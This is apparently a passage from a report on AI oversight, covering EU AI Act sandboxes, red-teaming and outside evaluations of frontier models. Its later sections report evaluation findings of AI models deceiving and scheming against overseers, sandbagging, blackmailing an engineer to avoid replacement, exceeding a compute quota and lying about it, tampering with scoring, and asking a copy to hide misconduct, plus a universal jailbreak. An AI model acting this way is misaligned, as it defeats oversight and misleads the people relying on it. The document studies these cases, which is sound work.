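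Article 57 also protects a participating company from fines for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other EU laws if the authorities responsible for them took part in the supervision and gave guidance. Someone harmed by a test can still sue the company for compensation.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The company can also ask for written proof of what it carried out successfully. Both documents can help the company show that its system complies with the act. The authorities that police the market, and the private bodies that certify some high-risk systems, must take them "positively into account" to speed up the assessment to a reasonable extent. Schultz's presentation for the Norwegian Digitalisation Agency, *Sandkasser etter KI-forordningen*,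 lists relief from fines and use in certification among the reasons to join.

Article 57 does not give an unfavourable exit report an equivalent negative effect. It does not require an assessor to presume that the system fails to comply, or to examine it more closely. The company may use the report as evidence, but the article does not oblige it to. For many high-risk systems, the company carries out the conformity assessment itself, so there may be no outside assessor to read the report before launch.

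A bad report could still have consequences. A company that ignores the guidance loses its protection from fines. The authority running the sandbox also keeps its ordinary powers, and if it later investigated a dangerous product, its staff would already know where to look. But the authority would have to decide to investigate, whereas the benefit of a good report is written into the act.

An exit report can appear on the EU's public information platform only if both the company and the national authority agree. The authorities must also publish annual reports, or summaries of them, covering incidents and lessons learned. These might show that some projects failed, without naming them. Norway is more open, since its data protection authority, Datatilsynet, publishes the plans and exit reports of its sandbox projects. Under the European rule, NAV, the Norwegian welfare agency, could have kept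 its report off the platform by refusing consent.

The AI Act might also have changed the result in NAV's case. According to Schultz's presentation, sandboxes under the Act allow the use of personal data to develop and test certain systems, including some that improve public services. A model for planning sick-leave meetings could plausibly qualify, which might give a similar agency some of the legal basis that NAV lacked. The permission would cover only work inside the sandbox, so the agency would still need a legal basis for using the finished model.

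### New deadlines in 2026

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI gave national authorities until 2 August 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law firm Cooley reports that the amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline.

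The start dates for the obligations on high-risk systems have moved too. In the text adopted by the European Parliament, the obligations apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law. A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will have four months before the rules for stand-alone systems apply. Norwegian projects were planned to last three to six months, and approving their reports then took longer than either the participants or the authority wanted. Some companies may therefore have to comply before their exit report is ready.

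The detailed rules were late as well. In December 2025 the Commission published a draft implementing act on how to set up and run the sandboxes, and asked for comments by January 2026. It had not adopted a final version by April, so countries were designing their schemes without one. In August 2025 Spain was the only member state with a working AI sandbox. The sandbox took in 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority drew on the experience to publish compliance guidelines that December.

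If some countries' sandboxes are less strict or have fewer staff, companies may choose those, much as a sponsor can take a weak study to a permissive ethics board. A refusal in one country would stop the project only if regulators in the next country knew about it and took it seriously.

### The charge of riskwashing

Critics argue that sandboxes make risky products look safer than they are, because the public sees that a company worked with the regulator but not how little the regulator may have checked. They call this "riskwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Allen, a law professor at American University in Washington, argues more broadly that ten years of financial sandboxes have produced evidence that they help the participating firms, but hardly any that they help the public. She also thinks close contact with a few selected firms creates ideal conditions for capture, in which regulators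 come to share the outlook of the companies they supervise.

Some of the best evidence for the riskwashing charge comes from research favourable to sandboxes. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that firms in the FCA's sandbox were better able to raise capital. Testing may have reduced uncertainty about the firms and the rules that applied to them. But as Allen points out, the economists did not rule out that investors treated selection itself as a "stamp of approval". If so, firms start to benefit on entry, before the regulator has had time to find anything wrong.

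The Norwegian company Secure Practice shows how this might work. It entered the sandbox with a plan to profile employees by the cybersecurity risk they pose to their employer, so that each could receive suitable training. Digdir's slides quote its chief executive as saying that, thanks to the sandbox, the company could now roll out Norwegian innovation across Europe. According to the slides, the company also received full marks in an assessment of its project's relevance and benefit to the EU, partly because of the legal questions it had worked through with Datatilsynet. The company may have deserved the credit, and the work may have improved its product. But Datatilsynet does not approve products, and a customer who heard the story could easily conclude that it had approved this one.

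Regulators reply that a sandbox exists for learning and early correction. In its report on the sandbox's first year, the FCA counted its work with firms to build safeguards into their tests as a success. Norwegian officials told the evaluators that the authority gave no approval and that results had to be public so that participants would not gain an unfair advantage. On this view, a low number of refusals is not a failing, because a company that corrects a fault during a workshop does not need to be refused at the end.

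The NAV case supports the regulators to some extent. Datatilsynet found a serious legal problem in a powerful public agency's nearly finished tool and published the finding, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sandboxes only flatter their participants. But NAV is not a start-up looking for investors, and the problem could be blamed on outdated legislation. A private company whose product was itself at fault would have more to lose from such a report.

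The evidence on learning is mixed. Participants were very satisfied, and the evaluators thought they could hardly have got the same help elsewhere. But several outside experts said the results were not shared widely enough and mostly reached people who already followed Datatilsynet's work. Datatilsynet did little to measure who used its reports. The evaluators found that Datatilsynet had limited technical expertise and could not match the specialists on some projects. Its staff were well placed to notice a missing legal basis, as they did with NAV, but might not have noticed a subtle fault in a model.

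The riskwashing charge would be easier to judge if regulators published what happened to each project after it left the sandbox. The Norwegian ministries that paid for the sandbox asked Datatilsynet to report the number and type of projects, the reasons for choosing them, the expected benefits and the resources used. The list does not include whether participants followed the advice or ever launched their products.

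## What happens when red-teamers find a serious fault before release?

When red-teamers find a serious fault in an AI system, the developer usually repairs what it can and then releases the system. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises. AI companies ran five on their own models, and the sixth took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference. All six exposed risky or harmful behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model.

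Six exercises are too few to estimate a refusal rate. The researchers also found them by searching public reports and news stories, which would probably have missed a model a company abandoned after a disastrous exercise.

### How an engagement runs

The US military coined the term "red-teaming" for war games in which some of its own forces played the enemy and probed its defences for weaknesses (*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*, 2024). Since 2022, OpenAI has invited outsiders to probe its AI systems in a similar way. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company organises this work.

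OpenAI's staff first decide which risks to examine, based on early test results and the abilities they expect the model to have. They then recruit people with relevant expertise, who can suggest other areas to test. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, OpenAI was more concerned with misinformation and bias.

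The company also chooses which version of the model the testers see, and every choice has a drawback. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the findings may be out of date by launch. A later version is closer to the final product but presumably leaves less time for repairs. Only the released system fully represents what people will use, but testing it means waiting until people are already using it.

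Testers usually record their findings in a set format: the prompt and the model's answer, the type of harm, a risk rating such as low, medium or high, and the reasons for that rating. Ahmad and colleagues do not list a recommendation on release among the usual elements of these reports. OpenAI's staff compare the resulting list of faults with the company's policies. If a policy covers the behaviour, they decide whether the model broke it. If none does, they may write a new policy or change how the model is supposed to behave. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable.

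The developer then makes repairs, sometimes lets the testers try again, and decides by itself whether to release the system. Feffer and colleagues point out that a company's own red team may never recommend blocking a release, because it has a conflict of interest. Outsiders may be more willing to recommend it, but they often have no power to block one. A US executive order, since rescinded, required developers of the most powerful models to share their red-team results with the government, but it didn't require them to get permission to release.

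### DALL-E 2 and the trusted users

In February 2022 OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to test DALL-E 2, a system that generates images from written descriptions. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), one of the researchers' main suggestions was to limit the first release to trusted users. OpenAI agreed and at first let only about 400 people use the system, and only for non-commercial purposes. They were OpenAI employees and board members, along with academics and artists the company had picked.

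The testers also found a category of prompts that got past the defences against sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before the launch. Bias was harder to fix. DALL-E 2 tended to reproduce stereotypes of gender and race, for instance when asked for a picture of a lawyer or a flight attendant. When OpenAI's researchers tried removing sexual content from the training data, partly to protect women from harm, the system generated fewer images of women overall. OpenAI launched the preview with these biases unsolved and described them in a public document on the system's risks.

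Some testers reportedly also urged OpenAI to limit face generation. OpenAI did restrict faces at first, but accounts differ on how. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* describes a block on generating them, while Vice's *DALL-E Is Now Generating Realistic Faces of Fake People* describes a change in what users could share. The Decoder reports that OpenAI imposed the restriction because it feared fraud with fake images of celebrities and politicians. This reason is consistent with the testers' reported advice, but it does not show that the advice caused the restriction.

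OpenAI later relaxed these limits. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) reports that by 18 May users had created more than 3 million images, and that OpenAI planned to admit up to 1,000 more people a week. After adding two safety measures against deceptive images, the company allowed realistic faces of people who do not exist. It still rejected uploaded photographs that contained realistic faces, and listed this restriction among the improvements that gave it the confidence to invite more users. The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 now lets you upload and edit faces* reports that OpenAI then lifted that restriction too, because it believed it could keep the feature safe. Public figures remained a concern, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* includes tests of whether the next version refuses or rewrites requests for images of them.

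Whether the advice to start with trusted users counts as a verdict to stop depends on whether OpenAI had planned a wider release of DALL-E 2. It may not have, since it had first released GPT-3, an earlier text generator, to a limited group of vetted developers and companies. The advice was also fairly easy to accept, because OpenAI could follow it and still launch. Miles Brundage, then the company's head of policy research, told Vox that some researchers were eager to release the system because competitors were catching up. Advice to keep DALL-E 2 in the laboratory for a year would have been a better test of the red-teamers' influence.

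### The GPT-4o update and the testers' doubts

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

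The testers in this case were OpenAI's own experts, so this was not a cooperative review, but the case is still useful because the company described how it overruled them. Before each launch, these experts spend time talking to the new model, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some said the updated model felt slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy itself, which OpenAI had no pre-launch test to measure.

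The model did well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the experts' impressions alone. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call".

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it later said that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The trial also partly measured whether users liked the answers. A model that flatters people is likely to do well in both training and the trial, so the trial was a poor way to settle the experts' doubts.

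After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as possible reasons to block a launch. It said it would block launches on the basis of people's impressions or indirect measurements, even if user trials looked good. It also said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch and add tests for sycophancy. Previously, the safety tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

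Under the old process, a launch could go ahead if nobody had raised a recognised safety problem. OpenAI has promised that someone will now have to explicitly approve the model's behaviour first. But it did not say how strong a doubt must be to block a launch, and it did not give testers a veto, so a tester who finds a model slightly off still has to convince the people who decide.

### GPT-5.5 and the repair the institute could not check

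Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking abilities and its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that in one of ten attempts, the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that might take an expert 20 hours. OpenAI still planned to offer the model to the public, relying on safeguards to keep the most dangerous abilities from most users. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used automated monitors to block dangerous answers, and let vetted security professionals apply for fewer restrictions.

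The institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards on many different requests. The Decoder reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious request in the test, including tasks in which the model acts over several steps. OpenAI responded by updating its safeguards several times. The institute tried to check the final version but could not because of a configuration issue, and OpenAI released the model without that check.

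OpenAI did have other evidence. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its own campaigns with outside red-teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for cyberattacks. This claim covers only attacks that testers had already found and confirmed, so it does not show how long an expert would need to find a new one. The institute's test had measured that time, but nobody has published a second figure for the repaired version.

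The finding was alarming, but Transformer does not mention any advice from the institute to delay the launch. Giving no such advice would fit the institute's earlier description of itself as a constructive partner that does not certify models. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the repairs had worked, and that no developer should decide alone whether to release such a model. He does not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous. The repairs may have worked, and OpenAI could also monitor users and ban suspicious accounts. Anthropic was withholding its comparable Mythos model from the public at the time, but Hashim notes that nothing would have stopped it from releasing Mythos in the same way.

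The configuration issue may have been an ordinary mishap, and nothing suggests that OpenAI caused it on purpose. More importantly, it did not delay the release. A medical study would have had to wait for an ethics board's answer, but OpenAI could launch without the institute's.

OpenAI said it was continuing to test the safeguards of its next model, GPT-5.6, during a preview period. It would reproduce each reported jailbreak, fix the fault and test again. It had also used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. This is a serious effort to fix faults, but a retest by the developer does not replace one by the people who found the fault.

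### Larger collections of red-team results

The largest published collection of red-team operations is Microsoft's. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company's in-house red team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products by October 2024. The team only identifies risks, and each product's staff develop the fixes. The paper gives no figures for how often red-teaming delays, restricts or stops a release, though with so many products Microsoft could have shown this.

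"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" describes five operations in some detail but reports a repair in only one. In that operation, the team found that a video-processing application relied on an outdated component, which could have let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal systems. The staff responsible updated the component and isolated it from the network. The other four operations examined harmful answers from a model that reads images, automated scams, a chatbot's replies to people in distress, and gender bias in generated pictures. For these, Bullwinkel and colleagues explain what the team tested but not what changed in the product afterwards.

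The kind of fault may partly explain the difference. An outdated component has a known remedy, and anyone can check whether a newer version is in place. A harmful answer from a language model is harder to deal with, because the red team may not know how often it will occur, why it occurred or which other prompts would produce it. People may also disagree about whether the answer is harmful. Microsoft therefore put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of attack and repair.

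Feffer and colleagues also struggled to find out how faults were repaired. Only three of their six cases came with public examples of the harmful behaviour, and one of those included a full set of 38,961 attacks. Developers often left out the details of their repairs, so outsiders could not tell whether the repairs adequately addressed the risks. The amount of testing also varied widely. Two exercises lasted six or seven months before release, while members of the public recruited as testers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Some of these testers kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce, and left harder kinds unexamined.

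### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every worry about AI safety "verges on security theater", meaning a display that reassures people without protecting them. Their reason is that companies and researchers use the term for very different activities, with no agreed standard for who should do the testing, what they should look for or what the developer should disclose. A company can therefore truthfully say it has red-teamed a model whether the testing took an afternoon or six months.

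The evidence is against any charge that red-teaming achieves nothing. During tests of GPT-4o's voice feature, red-teamers found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked. OpenAI used their data to build safeguards and a test that detects departures from the approved voices. Red-teaming also led to stronger filters in DALL-E 2 and to Anthropic's repair of its monitoring software within a day. Feffer and colleagues themselves found that in all six of their cases, red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

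However, most of this evidence comes from the developers, who also have some control over what outsiders can add. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes contract terms that require outside assessors to get the company's written approval before they publish. OpenAI says it reviews their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several assessors have published detailed reports. The company treats red-teaming as a separate activity, so the terms for red-teamers may differ. If they are similar, an outside red-teamer who thought a repair was inadequate would need OpenAI's approval before publishing that view.

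The charge is more persuasive when a company uses red-teaming as proof that a model is safe to release. Red-teamers can nearly always find something. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that if a language model has any chance of producing a given output, some long enough prompt will elicit it. A rule against releasing any model with a known jailbreak would therefore block almost every release. Developers understandably don't follow such a rule, so they need some way to decide which faults are serious enough to delay a launch.

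Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that, since no system is completely secure, developers should aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. Six hours of expert work is one such cost, but OpenAI can use that figure to decide whether to release GPT-5.5 only if someone has decided how many hours would be enough. Ahmad and colleagues, writing about OpenAI's own programme, say that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold developers accountable for the risks it uncovers. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged that the safeguards against cyberattacks reduced the risks sufficiently.

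## Has an outside evaluator ever stopped a frontier model?

No outside evaluator is publicly known to have stopped the release of a frontier model. The one clear verdict to stop came in 2025, when Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic retrained the model and released a later version. The other published evaluations mostly describe what a model can do or how it behaves, and leave the decision to the developer.

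### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo to catch problems that its own tests might miss, and gave it an early snapshot of the model, saved partway through training. Apollo put the snapshot in invented situations where deceiving people would help it reach a goal. In most of the tests, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins) told the snapshot to pursue the goal "at any cost".

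Anthropic printed Apollo's summary of the results in the model's system card. The snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model Apollo had studied. It was also much more prone to scheme, or work secretly against the people in charge of it. When Apollo asked it what it had done, it sometimes kept lying. In some runs it forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself or tried to write self-propagating worms. It could also underperform on purpose if it learned that a high score would lead its developers to withdraw it.

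Apollo advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally", which covered use by Anthropic's own staff as well as a public launch. It objected because the snapshot deceived people so often when deception was useful. Apollo did not think the snapshot could cause a catastrophe. Its schemes would probably have failed in practice, and it was worse than two earlier Claude models at sabotaging other AI systems.

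Anthropic's own tests had already revealed much the same behaviour. The company blamed most of it on the snapshot obeying harmful system prompts far too readily. In one simulation, an early version told to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets tried to find a seller of weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left a dataset out of fine-tuning, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. The missing dataset was the only one in fine-tuning that contained harmful system prompts. Anthropic restored it but did not think the omission was the only cause, and made several other changes to the training.

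The changes greatly reduced this fault. Anthropic had also tested whether the model would help an app sell sham medical products. Early snapshots almost always complied, while the final model complied about as rarely as previous Claude models.

Anthropic had some reservations about Apollo's tests because none used an ordinary prompt asking for a helpful and honest assistant, and details such as a company called "SocialMedia Co." made the situations look artificial. These are fair reasons to doubt that the snapshot would deceive ordinary users as often, but weaker reasons to dismiss the comparison with other models, because Apollo largely followed methods from its earlier work. Anthropic itself called the increase over its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, "highly concerning".

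The system card gives no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. Anthropic relied on its own automated audits, which included similar scenarios, and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. As with the jailbreak in GPT-5.5, the evidence that the repair worked came from the developer. Anthropic had good evidence that the model no longer obeyed most harmful system prompts. But it thought the earlier obedience explained Apollo's findings "largely but not entirely", so a retest could have shown how much of the deception remained.

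Anthropic disclosed other problems that remained. In one test, it gave the model a role at a fictional company and emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails said that its replacement shared its values. The scenario left it only two options, blackmail or accepting the replacement. Anthropic judged the model's overall tendency to misbehave comparable to that of earlier models.

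Apollo's advice was a verdict to stop, but it is hard to tell how much influence it had. Anthropic already knew about most of the behaviour and would probably have changed the early snapshot before launch anyway. The advice would have been a better test of an evaluator's power if it had concerned the version Anthropic was about to release, because the company would then have had to delay the launch or overrule Apollo in public.

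### Evaluations without a verdict

In 2024 the US and UK government institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They compared its abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology with those of earlier models, and published the results in December without recommending for or against release.

METR had 15 days to test early versions of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini before their release in April 2025. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of tasks it completes half the time. According to OpenAI's system card, this was about an hour and a half for o3, which exceeded METR's projections from earlier models. METR also caught o3 cheating in about 1 percent of attempts. One task was to make a computation run faster, and o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments, for example by changing how the program measured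 time.

METR did not think these results showed a significant risk of catastrophe, but it warned that testing a finished model gives only limited assurance that it is safe. It saw no sign that o3 was deliberately hiding its abilities, though the model's answers would not necessarily have revealed this if it had been.

Apollo also tested o3 and found behaviour similar in kind to what it would report in Claude Opus 4. In one test, o3 had too little computing time for an urgent job and was told not to change its quota, but it raised the quota from 100 credits to 500. When an administrator asked about this, o3 claimed to have stayed within the limit and invented another explanation for its success. But both o3 and o4-mini scored lower than o1 on Apollo's scheming tests, and Apollo thought that catastrophic harm from scheming was unlikely. It warned of smaller harms, such as a model misleading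 a user about a mistake in its code. Apollo did not object to o3, which also deceived people, so it seems to have objected to Claude Opus 4 because of how often and how actively that model deceived them.

A third evaluator, Pattern Labs, tested whether o3 could carry out cyberattacks. The model solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI also gave both government institutes early access. Its system card lists the subjects they tested, such as biological and cyber capabilities, but not what they found.

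In June 2026 METR had a more basic problem, because it could not reliably measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) reports how much the time horizon depends on the treatment of these attempts:

- If every instance of cheating counts as a failure, the estimate is 11.3 hours.
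- If METR discards those attempts, it is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

The upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, and that it fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own measurement had failed, so it relied instead on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI began the launch the same day, though only for a small group of partners. Its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) attributes this limit to a request from the US government.

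OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company, in some of which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR was somewhat reassured, reasoning that if OpenAI could detect such open misbehaviour, it would probably also detect something worse. METR would be more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This interpretation is reasonable, but it makes a verdict to stop harder to reach, because visible misconduct suggests that the monitoring works and a clean record might be either good news or a sign of concealment. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell which, and that a traditional test before release cannot provide that access.

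METR's evaluations of Claude models in 2026 had similar limits. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. Partly because of a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic, METR thought the model was probably still unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks. Days later, Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, for all customers. The cause was US export controls (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*), not an evaluator's verdict.

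For the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR (2026) ten business days of access, along with the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR relied mainly on this information and supplemented it with its own tests. Some evaluators get less time, but more time does not help much if the tasks are too easy.

METR had another ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) says this work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. However, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says the company had determined that the model was far from replacing its researchers and that AI had not doubled the pace of development, then adds that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That may be accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean that an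 outsider had checked whether the model was below the company's limit.

METR recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, almost seven weeks before they appeared with the model's system card. METR (2026) found the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, but unlikely to automate AI research fully. METR tested a snapshot that it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Early testing leaves more time for repairs, as it did with Claude Opus 4, but the findings may not describe the version that people use.

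| Model | Evaluator | Access and time | Main finding | Verdict on release | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, 2024 | US and UK government institutes | Access before release | Comparison with earlier models' abilities | None | Released it |
| o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | METR | Early versions, 15 days | o3 had a time horizon of about 1.5 hours and sometimes cheated | None | OpenAI released both |
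| o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | Apollo Research | Early and near-final versions | Some deception, but less scheming than o1 | None | Released both |
| o3 and o4-mini, 2025 | Pattern Labs | Early and near-final versions | Solved none of the hard cyberattack challenges | None | Released both |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo Research | One early snapshot | Very frequent strategic deception | Advised against any deployment | Anthropic retrained it and released a later version |
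| GPT-5.5, 2026 | AI Security Institute | Model and safeguards | Universal jailbreak after six hours | None known | Updated the safeguards and released it without the institute's check |
| Claude Mythos 5, 2026 | METR | Access to run 38 tasks | No upper limit on abilities found | None known | Released it, then disabled it under export controls |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | METR | Final version, a version without safeguards, and raw reasoning | No robust measurement | None | Released it to selected partners first |
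| Claude Opus 5.5, 2026 | METR | Ten business days | Consistent with Anthropic's own assessment, according to Anthropic | None known | Released it |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 2026 | METR | Early snapshot | Probably cannot fully automate AI research | None known | Released it |

One verdict in ten rows is not a refusal rate, because the table includes only evaluations with published findings.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

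METR also reviews some of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that a particular danger from its models is low. It is easier for a reviewer to reject an argument than to reject a model, and METR has criticised these reports quite sharply.

The first review, in October 2025, concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR (2025) thought the claim was imprecise about which tasks it covered, and did not think it applied to simple reasoning about harmful goals. In theory, the model could do a lot of "instinctual" harmful reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not expose. METR considered this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities, and agreed that the risk was low.

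In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic let METR read the unredacted version and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). They disagreed mainly about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested and perhaps behave better as a result. METR (2026) thought this might have weakened Anthropic's results. It also knew of some mild misbehaviour that the company's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible".

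METR's harshest review, published in May 2026, dealt with the risk that Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research. METR (2026) objected that the internal survey Anthropic relied on, about how people used the model, had too few responses and overly coarse questions, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. Without other evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with that claim.

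METR did agree in the end because it had other evidence. Its own tests suggested that the model could not automate research in important fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. The March review also based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. It is sensible to use such evidence once it exists, but a reviewer who has to decide before launch cannot have it. If METR had held a veto and had only Anthropic's report to judge, it might well have deferred its decision in May. But the model was already public and METR accepted the company's conclusion, so neither review ended in a verdict to stop.

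In both 2026 reviews, Anthropic revised its reports in response to criticism, and METR published separate reviews of the original and revised versions. Readers can therefore still read the first objection and more easily see what Anthropic repaired. METR recommends starting with its review of the original.

The reviews are also optional. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, and thinks it should next time.

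METR carried out a more extensive assessment of Anthropic that autumn, this time of how much AI was accelerating the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR had negotiated the right to disclose these redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what it means.

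### What evaluators claim for their own work

Evaluators often say explicitly that a published evaluation does not certify that a model is safe. The UK's AI Security Institute considers the science too immature for certification. It would eventually like to set thresholds and decide in advance which test results would exceed them. Until someone does this, a model cannot formally fail an evaluation. An evaluator that finds an alarming result has to argue about how alarming it is after the developer has seen it.

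In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned that nobody should interpret the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". The warning is about authority and publication rather than science. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report, and OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions because of their review.

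METR nonetheless called the evaluation "an excellent step forward". It prefers to develop the methods first, without the added friction of a formal oversight relationship. The argument has some force, since a veto is of little use to an evaluator who cannot measure what a model can do. The drawback is that developers keep releasing models while the methods improve. (An embedded evaluator, like the METR employee who spent three weeks at Anthropic, can see much more.)

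### Evaluations known only as totals

Many known evaluations have no public report. The AI Security Institute's early account of its work mentions "several pre-deployment tests" without listing them. CAISI, the American centre, gives a total of more than 40 evaluations. Neither statement shows how many evaluations raised serious concerns or how the developers responded.

METR's record is easier to follow. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer and the other three, all on Chinese models, without the developer's involvement. The list omits METR's summaries for Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1. Not all the partnership reports came out before the model's release. For example, OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, and METR published its report in August.

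The American record has become harder to assess. In June 2026, Hsiao's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026) relayed a newspaper report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The newspaper cited several people familiar with the matter. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, confirmed that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Congress had started asking in August why publication had stopped.

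The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has no permanent director and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear this could lead the government to soften findings the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

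The rules for future tests are not public either. The White House announced in August 2026 that it had finalised a voluntary framework for evaluating advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or when companies would start using them. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for information and reached an agreement with the government in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. If the framework lets officials object to a release, outsiders cannot know how often they do so or by what standard.

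Some of this secrecy may be justified, since a detailed report on how a model helps with a cyberattack could help an attacker. But the government could publish the number of tests and objections without revealing any method of attack.

### What confidential reviews could hide

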